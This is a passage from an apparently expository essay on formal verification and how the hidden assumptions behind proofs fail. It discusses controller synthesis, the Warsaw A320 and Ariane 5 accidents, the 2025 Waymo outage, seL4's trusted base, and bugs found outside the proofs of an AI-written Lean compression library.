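| 40 m | 6.7 m/s² |
| 60 m | 4 m/s² |

An assumption that sets a separate limit for each quantity is stronger than this formula. It is sufficient to assume that the car detects the obstacle at a distance of at least 35 metres and that the road allows braking of at least 8 m/s². Limits of 60 metres and 4 m/s² are also sufficient. Neither assumption covers a car that detects the obstacle at 45 metres on a road that allows 6 m/s², although that car stops in time.

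*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) similarly defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which the property still holds. The parameters are numerical and can represent wind, the vehicle's mass, or errors in sensors and steering.

Other deviations are changes in what people do. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) models an environment as a set of states with transitions between them, and a deviation as a set of extra transitions. The paper's tool finds every maximal deviation, meaning one where adding any other transition would violate either the property or a stated limit on what the environment can do.

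They tested it on models of two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and the later Therac-25, which gave several patients fatal overdoses. A part called the flattener must be in place when either machine fires an X-ray beam. In the normal procedure, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. An ordinary model checker confirms that both machines are safe if the nurse follows this procedure.

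The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differ when the nurse deviates from the expected procedure. Suppose the nurse selects electrons by mistake, presses the "up" key and changes the selection to X-rays. The Therac-20 has hardware that prevents the beam from firing until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no such hardware, so a nurse who fires the beam quickly enough can give the patient an unflattened X-ray beam. The tool reported that the Therac-25 tolerates strictly less than the Therac-20. When the team changed the Therac-25 model to ignore the keyboard from the "beam ready" message until the flattener is in place, the two became equally tolerant.

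Trying every deviation separately is impractical. An environment with 5 states and 5 kinds of action has 125 possible transitions, so if the original model contains 5 of them, there are 2<sup>120</sup> sets of additions to try. Meira-Góes and colleagues use a faster method that computes which added transitions must be blocked to prevent a violation, but its worst-case complexity is still exponential.

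The method can add only transitions between states and actions already in the model. The team based its Therac-25 model on published descriptions of the machine, whose fatal flaw was already well known, so they knew which keys to include. If a model of the Thule radar had left out the moon, the same calculation would not have revealed the omission.

### Vacuous proofs

If assumptions contradict one another, no behaviour satisfies them all, so the statement "if the assumptions hold, the requirement holds" is true of any system and a proof of it is vacuous. Suppose one engineer writes that full braking always gives at least 6.7 m/s², and another, thinking of winter, writes that it never gives more than 4 m/s². A verifier given both assumptions will accept a car that never brakes. Li and colleagues require an assumption to be capable of being true, but this rule does not prevent the problem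 if engineers apply it to each assumption separately, because each is true of some roads.

A proof that rests on an impossible assumption guarantees nothing. In a contract, if the assumption A is empty, every behaviour lies outside it, so the saturated guarantee G contains every behaviour, whatever the supplier originally promised. "Never collide" then becomes the same contract as no promise at all. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) places this contract at the top of the refinement order, so every other contract refines it.

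A contradiction may also arise only in certain states, leaving the model at a dead end where the assumptions permit no next step. Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues (2015), in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, warn hardware designers that commercial model checkers may discard dead ends. This can make the results misleading, because a discarded run might have led to a violation. An engineer could cause this by assuming that every obstacle is always at least 5 metres from the car. The assumption appears to restrict only the obstacles, but it also removes every run in which the car drives up to one, so no collision can occur in the model.

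Engineers can check for a complete contradiction by asking the verifier to prove, under the same assumptions, that the car does collide. If it can prove both that the car collides and that it doesn't, no behaviour satisfies the assumptions. Engineers can also ask the verifier for a run that satisfies all of them.

Neither the assumptions nor the program has to be contradictory by itself. Gunter and colleagues, who introduced the patient monitor, pointed this out for the four-variable model of Parnas and Madey. They gave a control example that meets every proof obligation although no behaviour satisfies all the descriptions together. A version of it might concern a heater in a cold store:

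- NAT: the temperature m is always below zero, and the heater's power c is always above zero.
- REQ: the power equals the number of degrees below zero three seconds earlier, so c(t + 3) = −m(t).
- IN, SOF and OUT: the sensor, the software and the heater each pass on the value they receive after one second, so c(t + 3) = m(t).

The programmer forgot the minus sign. At −5 degrees, the power should be 5, but IN, SOF and OUT make it −5, which NAT excludes. No behaviour satisfies all four descriptions, so together they imply REQ, and the faulty software counts as acceptable. Checking each description separately would not reveal the mistake, because NAT describes a possible cold store, REQ is compatible with it, and the sensor, software and heater each have an output for every input.

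Gunter and colleagues therefore add a condition called relative consistency. Whenever the environment does something the description of the world allows, the machine must have a response, and the description must allow its responses too. The cold store fails this condition at −5 degrees, because the only response is a power of −5, which the description does not allow.

Finding one run that satisfies all the descriptions would not rule out contradictions under other conditions. If NAT also allowed a temperature and a power of exactly zero, a store that stayed at zero degrees forever would satisfy all the descriptions, including REQ, but the missing minus sign would still make them contradictory at every other temperature.

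### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In these examples, the people who wrote the descriptions made the proof empty, but a machine can also do so by its own actions. This is a particular risk in synthesis, where engineers write only a specification and a tool constructs a controller that satisfies it. Often no controller can meet the guarantees in every environment, so the engineers add assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) shows how to calculate an assumption that restricts only the environment and is as weak as possible.

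The tool then has to find a controller that satisfies "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". The controller can do this by making the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players is injured, and then injures one.

The example about requests and grants can be restated with a coffee machine. The assumption is that the customer keeps pressing the button for ever, but never presses it again before receiving a cup. The guarantee is that a cup arrives one step after every press. A machine that never delivers coffee satisfies this specification, because no customer can then meet the assumption. After the first press, the customer must either press again without having received a cup or never press again, and both violate the assumption.

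Synthesis tools can produce controllers that succeed by making the assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze three cells wide and two high. The controller moves one robot, which must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The assumption is that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. Walls force both through the middle column, so the controlled robot should wait there until the other has moved out of the way. Instead, the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits for the other to leave the lower left corner, then moves in and stays there for ever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the strategy counts as a success.

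Majumdar and colleagues also require the controller to be non-conflicting: at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to do what the assumption says it will keep doing. This excludes the coffee machine that never delivers and the robot that occupies the corner. In the robot's case, their algorithm finds the strategy of waiting instead. For this class of specifications, the computation required grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the standard method. The condition concerns what could still happen, so engineers cannot express it by adding a statement about what does happen in a single run.

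A simpler remedy, similar to Abadi and Lamport's stricter condition, requires the machine to keep its "never" guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its "never" assumptions. The coffee machine then fails as soon as the first cup does not arrive, because the customer has not yet done anything wrong. But if the machine guarantees only that a cup arrives eventually, it does not fail at any particular step, and it can still make the assumption false by delivering nothing.

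Engineers can also change the assumption. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls an assumption ensurable if no controller can make it false. For the coffee machine, they could assume that the customer presses once, then presses again only after receiving a cup, and always eventually presses again after receiving one. If the machine never delivers a cup, a customer who presses once and waits for ever still satisfies the assumption, so the machine violates its guarantee. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) is about computing assumptions that the environment can satisfy, that are strong enough for the controller to succeed, and that exclude none of the ways the two could cooperate.

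*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a test for whether a controller can meet its specification by making an assumption false. Engineers add a guarantee that nothing could satisfy and run the synthesis tool again. If the tool still finds a situation from which the controller can succeed, the controller must be making an assumption false.

These remedies do not determine what a controller does when the environment breaks an assumption without the controller's help. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification no longer requires anything, so the system might stop serving any of them. A better system would respond a little more slowly or turn away one plane. Bloem and colleagues reviewed methods for making controllers tolerate violations, keep trying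 when success is uncertain, and cooperate with their environment, and found that each method fell short in at least one respect.

### Environment models that allow too much

Engineers who want to avoid excluding anything that can really happen may make the opposite error and allow so much that the verifier raises false alarms. Seshia and colleagues expect this in rush-hour traffic, where they say it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. They accept such permissive models for device drivers, whose interface with the environment is well defined.

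Suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van as a car passes. If the model allows this at any moment and any distance, the verifier can always find a case where the pedestrian appears one metre in front of the car. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car can stop within a metre only at about 1.7 m/s or less, which is walking pace. The verifier will reject any faster car, however well its software works. The counterexample is physically possible but rare, and it does not help engineers distinguish careful driving from reckless driving.

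To reduce such alarms, Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers use probabilities where they can estimate them reliably and allow for the worst case elsewhere. They also propose representing uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. One formalism they recommend, the convex Markov decision process, can give a range for each probability instead of a single number.

For the van, observations might suggest that somebody steps out in front of between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 passing cars. If the engineers have no data on the distance, the model can assume that everyone who steps out is hit, which is the worst case. The verifier can then show that the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 10,000 per van. A car that passes 20 vans a day would average at most one collision in 500 days, a limit that is far too high. If further data showed that at most one in fifty of these pedestrians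 steps out within the car's stopping distance, the limit would fall to one collision in 25,000 days, or about 68 years.

This result depends on assumptions that the worst-case model did not need. The true probability must lie within the estimated range, and the observations must come from streets like those where the car will drive. The probability must also apply to the particular van the car is passing. Outside a school at the end of the day, children may step out a hundred times as often as the city's average pedestrian, and a limit calculated from the average would not hold there.

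## Why a valid guarantee can mislead in a new situation

The limit of one collision in 68 years could be right for the city's average street and badly wrong outside the school, although the calculation is the same in both places. Any verification result can mislead in this way. The argument has five steps:

1. A verification theorem is conditional: if φ holds, then ψ holds.
2. The full condition for applying the theorem to a real system is partly unstated.
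3. People who rely on the system hear the conclusion, often without the condition.
4. The situation changes, and the condition becomes false.
5. The theorem remains true but no longer gives any reason to expect ψ, and people who heard only the conclusion go on expecting it.

Step 1 is hard to dispute because it only describes the form of the theorem. A proof checker can list every premise, but this doesn't refute step 2, because somebody still has to check each premise against the world. Jackson warns that any general statement about an environment may have "an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

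Step 3 is a claim about people. Some competent users do read the conditions, but conditions easily get lost between the people who write them and the people who depend on them, as happened in two of the cases below.

Step 4 does not always happen. If a program sorts a list and then searches it, a proof can cover both the sorting and the search, and the list's order does not depend on conditions outside the program. The argument matters most where φ describes things that nobody controls.

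Step 5 is easy to overstate. A false assumption does not imply failure. The binary search, for example, still found two of its three targets in an unsorted list. A false assumption removes one reason to expect success, but there may be others, such as a good record of tests in the new conditions.

A more general objection is that tests have the same weakness, since they too cover only the conditions in which someone ran them. This is true, and a proof has the advantage that some of its conditions are in writing. The particular danger with a proof is that people may treat ψ as certain when the proof shows only that ψ follows from φ, which leaves ψ no more certain than φ.

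### Adding the risk that an assumption fails

Suppose that harm has a probability of at most ε on any trip where the assumptions hold, and that they fail on a proportion δ (delta) of trips. Then

P(harm) = P(harm | assumptions hold) × (1 − δ) + P(harm | assumptions fail) × δ ≤ ε + δ

The first conditional probability is at most ε, and the second, like any probability, is at most 1.

If ε is 10⁻⁹ and δ is 10⁻², the bound is 0.010000001. A proof that reduced ε to 10⁻¹² would lower the bound by about one part in ten million, while halving δ would almost halve it.

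The true risk may be far lower than the bound. If h is the probability of harm on a trip where the assumptions fail, the total risk is at most ε + hδ. Even if only one such trip in 1,000 ends in harm, hδ is 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times ε. The proof gives no value for h because it covers only trips on which the assumptions hold.

When a proof has several assumptions, δ is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one fails, whether or not the failures are independent. If ten assumptions each fail on one trip in 1,000, δ is at most one in 100.

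Engineers can estimate δ when the condition comes up often, someone has recorded it, and future conditions resemble the recorded ones. For example, weather records can show how often rainfall exceeds a shuttle's limit of 2.5 mm per hour. If an assumption holds in all of n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability of failure is about 3/n, so supporting a δ of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 trials, all without a failure.

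Like the probabilities for the parked van, these estimates assume that the observations resemble the conditions of use, which may be false in a new situation. Records do not give δ for an assumption that nobody has noticed, and past frequencies are a poor guide when an attacker chooses the conditions.

### The probability that software is perfect

Aviation regulators set numerical targets for failures, whereas a proof returns "yes" or "no". *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains the origin of the best-known target. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each may have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby considers random testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, provided that the test cases occur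 with the same probabilities as in real operation. Testers cannot measure a rate of 10⁻⁹, and Rushby cites a calculation that the tests could take 114,000 years.

To connect proofs with such targets, Rushby uses an idea from the computer scientist Bev Littlewood. Software is "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it runs. This is a stronger claim than correctness, because it implies that the requirements are right as well as that the program meets them. An assessor may not be sure that a program is perfect but can give a probability that it is. Perfect software never fails, and the assessor can cautiously suppose that imperfect software always does, so

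P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect)

This is the ε + δ bound with ε equal to zero and δ as the probability that the program is imperfect, rather than the probability that an assumption fails. These probabilities differ in kind, because an assumption about the weather may hold today and fail tomorrow, while a given program is either perfect or not. The probability of imperfection therefore expresses the assessor's uncertainty about the program.

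Rushby lists the ways a proof can succeed even though the software is imperfect. The requirements or assumptions may be wrong, someone may have formalised them wrongly or incompletely, or the verification tool may have accepted a false proof. He thinks a careful assessor could put the probability of errors in the formal statements at about 10⁻⁴, the probability of gaps in the analysis at a similar figure, and the probability of a tool error at 10⁻⁵ or less. He bases these figures on experienced judgement rather than measurement.

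Rushby leaves wrong requirements and assumptions out of his list of figures, although he believes they are the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. His reason is that such an error would undermine the safety case for the whole system, so it is not a weakness specific to formal verification. That is a sensible way to divide the work among assessors, but it means that his 10⁻⁴ covers the risk of writing an assumption down wrongly and excludes the risk that a correctly written assumption is false, which may be the largest risk to the aircraft's passengers.

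Rushby mainly applies the idea to a complex system with a simple verified monitor beside it. If the complex system fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the monitor is imperfect with probability 10⁻⁴, he multiplies the two to get 10⁻⁸. He also allows for a chance that something defeats both at once, as a shared false assumption could. If that chance is 10⁻⁵, the total is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the product.

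### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

Pilots slow a landing aircraft with wheel brakes, with ground spoilers (panels that destroy the lift of the wings) and by reversing the engines' thrust. Using full spoilers or reverse thrust in the air would be dangerous, so the A320's computers waited for signs that it had landed:

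- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing-gear legs, or both main wheels turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h).
- The thrust reversers needed the load on both legs.
- The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both legs to reach 80% of a calculated reference speed.

The explanation that van Lamsweerde cites, that the logic relied on the wheels turning, is therefore only part of the story.

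Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew faster than usual. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The crew banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorder registered contact on the left leg nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

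*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes. This left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, less than the 12.6 tonnes the two main legs needed between them. The spoilers' alternative condition, wheel speed, also failed because water on the runway and worn tyres made the wheels slide instead of spinning up. The computers relied on a given property of the environment, that when the aircraft is on the runway, either both legs carry the required load or both wheels turn fast enough, and this property did not hold for nine seconds.

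The pilots' operating manual gave a simpler condition. According to its entry on spoilers, reproduced in Ladkin's *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (1995), they extend "at MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). The entry does not mention a load of 6,300 kg. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends separate names for touchdown and "sensed" touchdown, because the computer has access only to the sensed value. The Commission found that the crew had the false impression that both legs were on the ground. It is reasonable to infer that they expected the spoilers to work at once, though this is not an official finding.

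Lufthansa had also relaxed one of Airbus's operating conditions. For windshear, the Airbus manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots to the approach speed, and Lufthansa's allowed 20. Leyman estimates that the braking logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal speed, which left a margin of 8 knots under the Airbus rule and 3 under Lufthansa's. Shortly before touchdown, the aircraft was 29 knots above the normal speed.

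The braking logic was one of several causes. The Commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had influenced those decisions and actions. Leyman calculated where the aircraft would have stopped if one factor had been different. He used 2,830 metres as the available runway length, and some of his inputs are estimates.

| Change | Stopping point, from the start of the runway |
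|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
| Braking devices respond without the delay | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |
| No sliding on water, so that the devices also respond sooner | about 2,350 m |

Any one of the last three changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so Leyman sees no point in trying to isolate a single cause. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) add the condition of the runway surface and the position of the embankment, which the official list of causes omits. Without an embankment there, the overrun might have been harmless. In the notation above, the embankment raised h but had no effect on δ.

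The official report does not mention a formal proof of the braking logic. Ladkin notes that the certification standard did not require mathematical verification, so it is unclear whether Airbus did any. The case therefore shows that software did what its designers specified while a condition behind the specification was false, but it does not show that a proof failed.

### The handbrake, and how to look for obstacles

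Van Lamsweerde's handbrake, which releases when the air conditioner speeds up the engine, is a teaching example and not an accident, but it does contain a deduction. The software releases the brake when the engine-speed signal reads "up", and three assumptions link this signal to the driver's wish to start:

- The signal reads "up" exactly when the engine speeds up.
- The engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator.
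- Someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start.

Replacing each condition with its equivalent turns a rule about a signal into a rule about what the driver wants. Each replacement is valid, but the air conditioner makes the second assumption false, so the conclusion is false too.

In obstacle analysis, engineers negate such an assumption and look for what could make the negation true. The assumption that an engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator can fail in two ways, because the engine may speed up when nobody presses it or fail to speed up when someone does. Engineers look for causes of each failure, then for causes of those causes, and arrange them in a tree that shows at each branch whether any one cause is enough or several must occur together.

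If a cause is likely and serious, the engineers change the assumption or add a requirement. Van Lamsweerde suggests releasing the brake only when something other than the air conditioning speeds up the engine, or replacing the engine signal with a button or a spoken command. Each repair needs the same analysis. For example, if the software only checked whether the air conditioning was on, a driver who used it all summer could press the accelerator and find the brake still locked.

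The method can also be applied to the A320, whose spoilers relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway has enough load on both legs or enough speed at both wheels. The assumption is false when neither condition is met. A bank alone can cause this for a moment, unlikely as it looks, because a wheel in the air carries no load and does not spin up. At Warsaw the bank fell from 3.2 degrees to 0.7 within three seconds. By then, high speed was keeping the load off the legs and water was keeping the wheels from turning.

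One storm can cause excess speed, a bank and a flooded runway on the same landing, since it brings the windshear warning that makes pilots add speed, the crosswind that makes them bank, and the rain. Suppose each condition occurs on one landing in 1,000. If they were independent, all three would coincide once in a billion landings. If one landing in ten on a flooded runway also involves the other two, they coincide once in 10,000 landings. An analyst who multiplied the separate probabilities would underestimate δ by a factor of 100,000.

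### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the units before launch and kept running for the first seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team resume a countdown quickly after a late interruption, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

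The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to an integer. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large to convert, which caused an error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors came from random hardware faults and the other unit would take over. The other unit was running the same software and shut down too.

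The developers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause it, protected four, and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data, and established that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers, because the program did not record the reason for leaving the variables unprotected.

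The reasoning was wrong for Ariane 5. We can only infer that it was sound for Ariane 4, but the rocket's record supports that inference. Furniss reported that the unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. If those launches were independent trials, we could say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure was at most about 5% per Ariane 4 launch. The launches don't limit the probability of failure for a rocket with a different trajectory.

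The Board describes an analysis by engineers, not a formal proof. A proof could have had the same gap, because the statement "if the number stays in range, the conversion succeeds" is true on both rockets. However, a verifier would have rejected the conversion until someone stated the range as an assumption, and an engineer could then have compared that range with the new trajectory. The Board similarly wanted a mandatory statement of operating limits for every device on which a mission depends.

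### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power failure. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, quotes Waymo as explaining that the problem arose because the requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike, which created a backlog and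 delayed the replies.

Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises the rate of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour. Each car stops and asks when in doubt, as its designers intended. That design works if requests are rare enough for someone to answer promptly, but a city-wide power cut makes many cars ask at once.

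The cars also made conditions worse for one another. The Stanford commentary describes robotaxis blocking one another, and suggests that clearing them may be difficult if the company's approach treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted mobile networks, which may have made it harder for cars to contact the staff.

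Waymo's own account is the source for the spike and the backlog. The account suggests that the design assumed a low and steady rate of requests, but it is unclear how much the mobile networks contributed. There is no public evidence that Waymo had formally verified any part of this arrangement, but a proof that each car stops when in doubt would have remained valid throughout the evening.

### How conditions change

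These cases illustrate different ways for an assumption to become false, which affect δ differently.

| Change | Example | Effect on δ |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse elsewhere | Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5 | May jump from almost 0 to almost 1 |
| Drift over time | Wear on three of the A320's four main tyres | Rises gradually |
| Rare combination | Speed, bank and water at Warsaw | Far above the product of the separate probabilities |
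| The system's own effects | Robotaxis queuing for replies and blocking one another | Rises with the number of systems in use |

Reuse is the easiest of these to catch, because somebody decides to reuse the system and can first compare the new conditions with the old ones. When conditions drift, no decision prompts that comparison. Van Lamsweerde observes that assumptions tend to be more volatile than other statements as the world changes, so someone has to recheck them periodically or a runtime monitor has to check them continuously.

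A long record of safe use may contain no example of a rare combination of conditions, and a small trial may not reveal effects that depend on how many machines are running. Ten robotaxis in a power cut would add little work for the staff who answer their requests, so a successful trial with ten is weak evidence about how a thousand would perform. Under Jackson's rule, E must describe the environment as it will be with the machine running, so it has to account for every copy of the machine.

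After each of the three real failures, people proposed changes of two kinds. The first kind makes a false assumption less likely or easier to discover. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes complete tests with realistic data, and Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo began updating its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. The second kind lowers h, the probability of harm once an assumption has failed. The Ariane board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of shutting down, and the Warsaw commission asked Airbus to consider letting pilots use spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency whatever the landing sensors indicated.

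Lowering h in this way can create another risk. The A320's logic was meant to prevent anyone from using these devices in flight, and a pilot who can override it on a flooded runway may also be able to override it by mistake in the air.

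## Verified software and what its proofs leave out

The A320's braking logic and Ariane 5's guidance software depended on physical conditions, such as the load on a wheel or the speed of a rocket. A program that only compresses files or encrypts messages also has an environment. A compiler translates the program into machine instructions, a processor carries them out, and a runtime (ready-made support code) supplies memory and opens files. Other programs may call the program, and attackers may choose its input. A proof's trusted computing base is the hardware, software and tools that the proof assumes are correct.

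### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification, and on some processors they extended the proof to the machine code. Their web page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, lists the conditions.

| Assumption | What has to be true | What the proof leaves out |
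|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines (on ARM processors) are correct | Errors on entering or leaving the kernel and in direct access to hardware |
| Hardware | The processor matches the formal model, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions | Faulty chips, or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
| Hardware management | The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Wrong behaviour caused by a badly managed cache |
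| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent initial state | Errors during start-up |
| Virtual memory | The developers found every condition that keeps the kernel's own memory accesses normal | Any condition they missed |
| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that write to memory by themselves are absent or behave properly | A device that overwrites the kernel |
| Side channels | The model contains every channel through which information can flow | Leaks through timing |

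A user can easily leave these conditions by adding an unverified driver for a device that uses direct memory access (DMA). A network card, for example, may copy incoming data into memory without going through the processor. If its driver gives it the wrong address, the card can overwrite the kernel, even if every instruction in the kernel is correct. An ordinary driver cannot do this, because the kernel restricts which memory it can reach. The developers therefore say that anyone who adds a driver for a DMA device must also verify that driver, or the proof no longer applies.

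Only the proof that secrets do not leak relies on the assumption about side channels, which the developers say is false. That proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

The developers of seL4 regard the list of assumptions as a strength, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. This argument is good for the assembly and boot code, which a reviewer can read in a few days, but weaker for "the hardware works correctly", a short statement that covers a whole processor the reviewer usually cannot inspect.

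The list of things users must trust can also shrink. On some processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because automatic tools check that the machine code matches the C code. They do have to trust those tools, and the developers consider two of them less trustworthy than their main proof checker.

### Leaks through timing

Suppose one program holds a password, another has access to the internet, and the kernel forbids them to communicate. Both use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The first program can send a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, or a 0 by doing nothing. When the second program runs next, it times a read of its own data, which takes longer if the first program has displaced that data from the cache. Neither program accesses the other's memory, so every step obeys the kernel's access rules.

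Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes work at UNSW Sydney to prove that seL4 can prevent timing leaks between programs. The kernel can divide the larger caches between programs, but it cannot divide the small caches inside each processor core, so it has to empty them whenever it switches from one program to another. Emptying them may take longer if the first program has been busy, and the second program could learn something from the delay. If emptying takes between 2 and 10 microseconds, the kernel always waits the full 10 to prevent this.

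The kernel can do this only if the processor supports it. An earlier study found that x86 and Arm processors had no instructions for emptying many of the structures inside a core, so software could not close some leaks. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a platform based on the open RISC-V processor design. Cheshire has an instruction that empties everything inside the core and then waits until a set time.

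The proof is still in progress and will apply only to hardware with such features. It would still be an improvement, because the theorem would rest on an assumption that a chip maker can satisfy and a buyer can ask about, instead of one known to be false.

Sison also points out that people who write programs for seL4 rely on its English reference manual, while the proof relates the kernel's C code to a formal specification. Nobody has yet proved that this specification gives programmers everything the manual leads them to expect. One difficulty is a call that makes a program wait for a signal from another program, because any number of unrelated events may occur in the kernel before the signal arrives. A proof has to show that none of them changes anything the waiting program relies on. Sison reports that proofs for some cases are almost complete.

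### A compression library written by AI agents

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs, and a small core program checks every proof. In 2026, ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and to prove theorems about it. One of the main theorems says that for any data and any compression level,

size(data) < 1,073,741,824 bytes ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

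The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. It does not cover compressed files made by someone else. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so the library also needs its theorems about the compression format.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes its author's test of the library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so an AI agent searching for bugs would not know that anyone had verified the code. The agent, a version of Claude, spent about 19 hours fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

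One bug was in the archive reader, the part that opens ZIP files, for which the agents had proved nothing. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. Hoare warned in 1969 that sums would do this on some machines. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and the program may read far more than that into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte file is again enough to trigger the bug.

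The tester says that Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, had presented lean-zip as correct from end to end and free of implementation bugs. The results suggest that verification worked where the agents applied it, since both bugs were outside the proofs, but that the public claim was too broad. People who install a ZIP library expect it to open ZIP files, and they cannot run it without the runtime. The test would not have contradicted a claim limited to the compression and decompression functions and conditional on a correct runtime.

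The absence of memory errors is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it may appear, because Lean manages memory automatically, which prevents many such errors even in programs with no theorems. The agent, unaware of the proofs, credited Lean's type system.

### Bugs around the verified part

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols.

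*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives a similar account of HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code. Over nine years, users most often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, for instance when it ran on types of computer the developers had not tested. The developers also twice found errors in the specifications.

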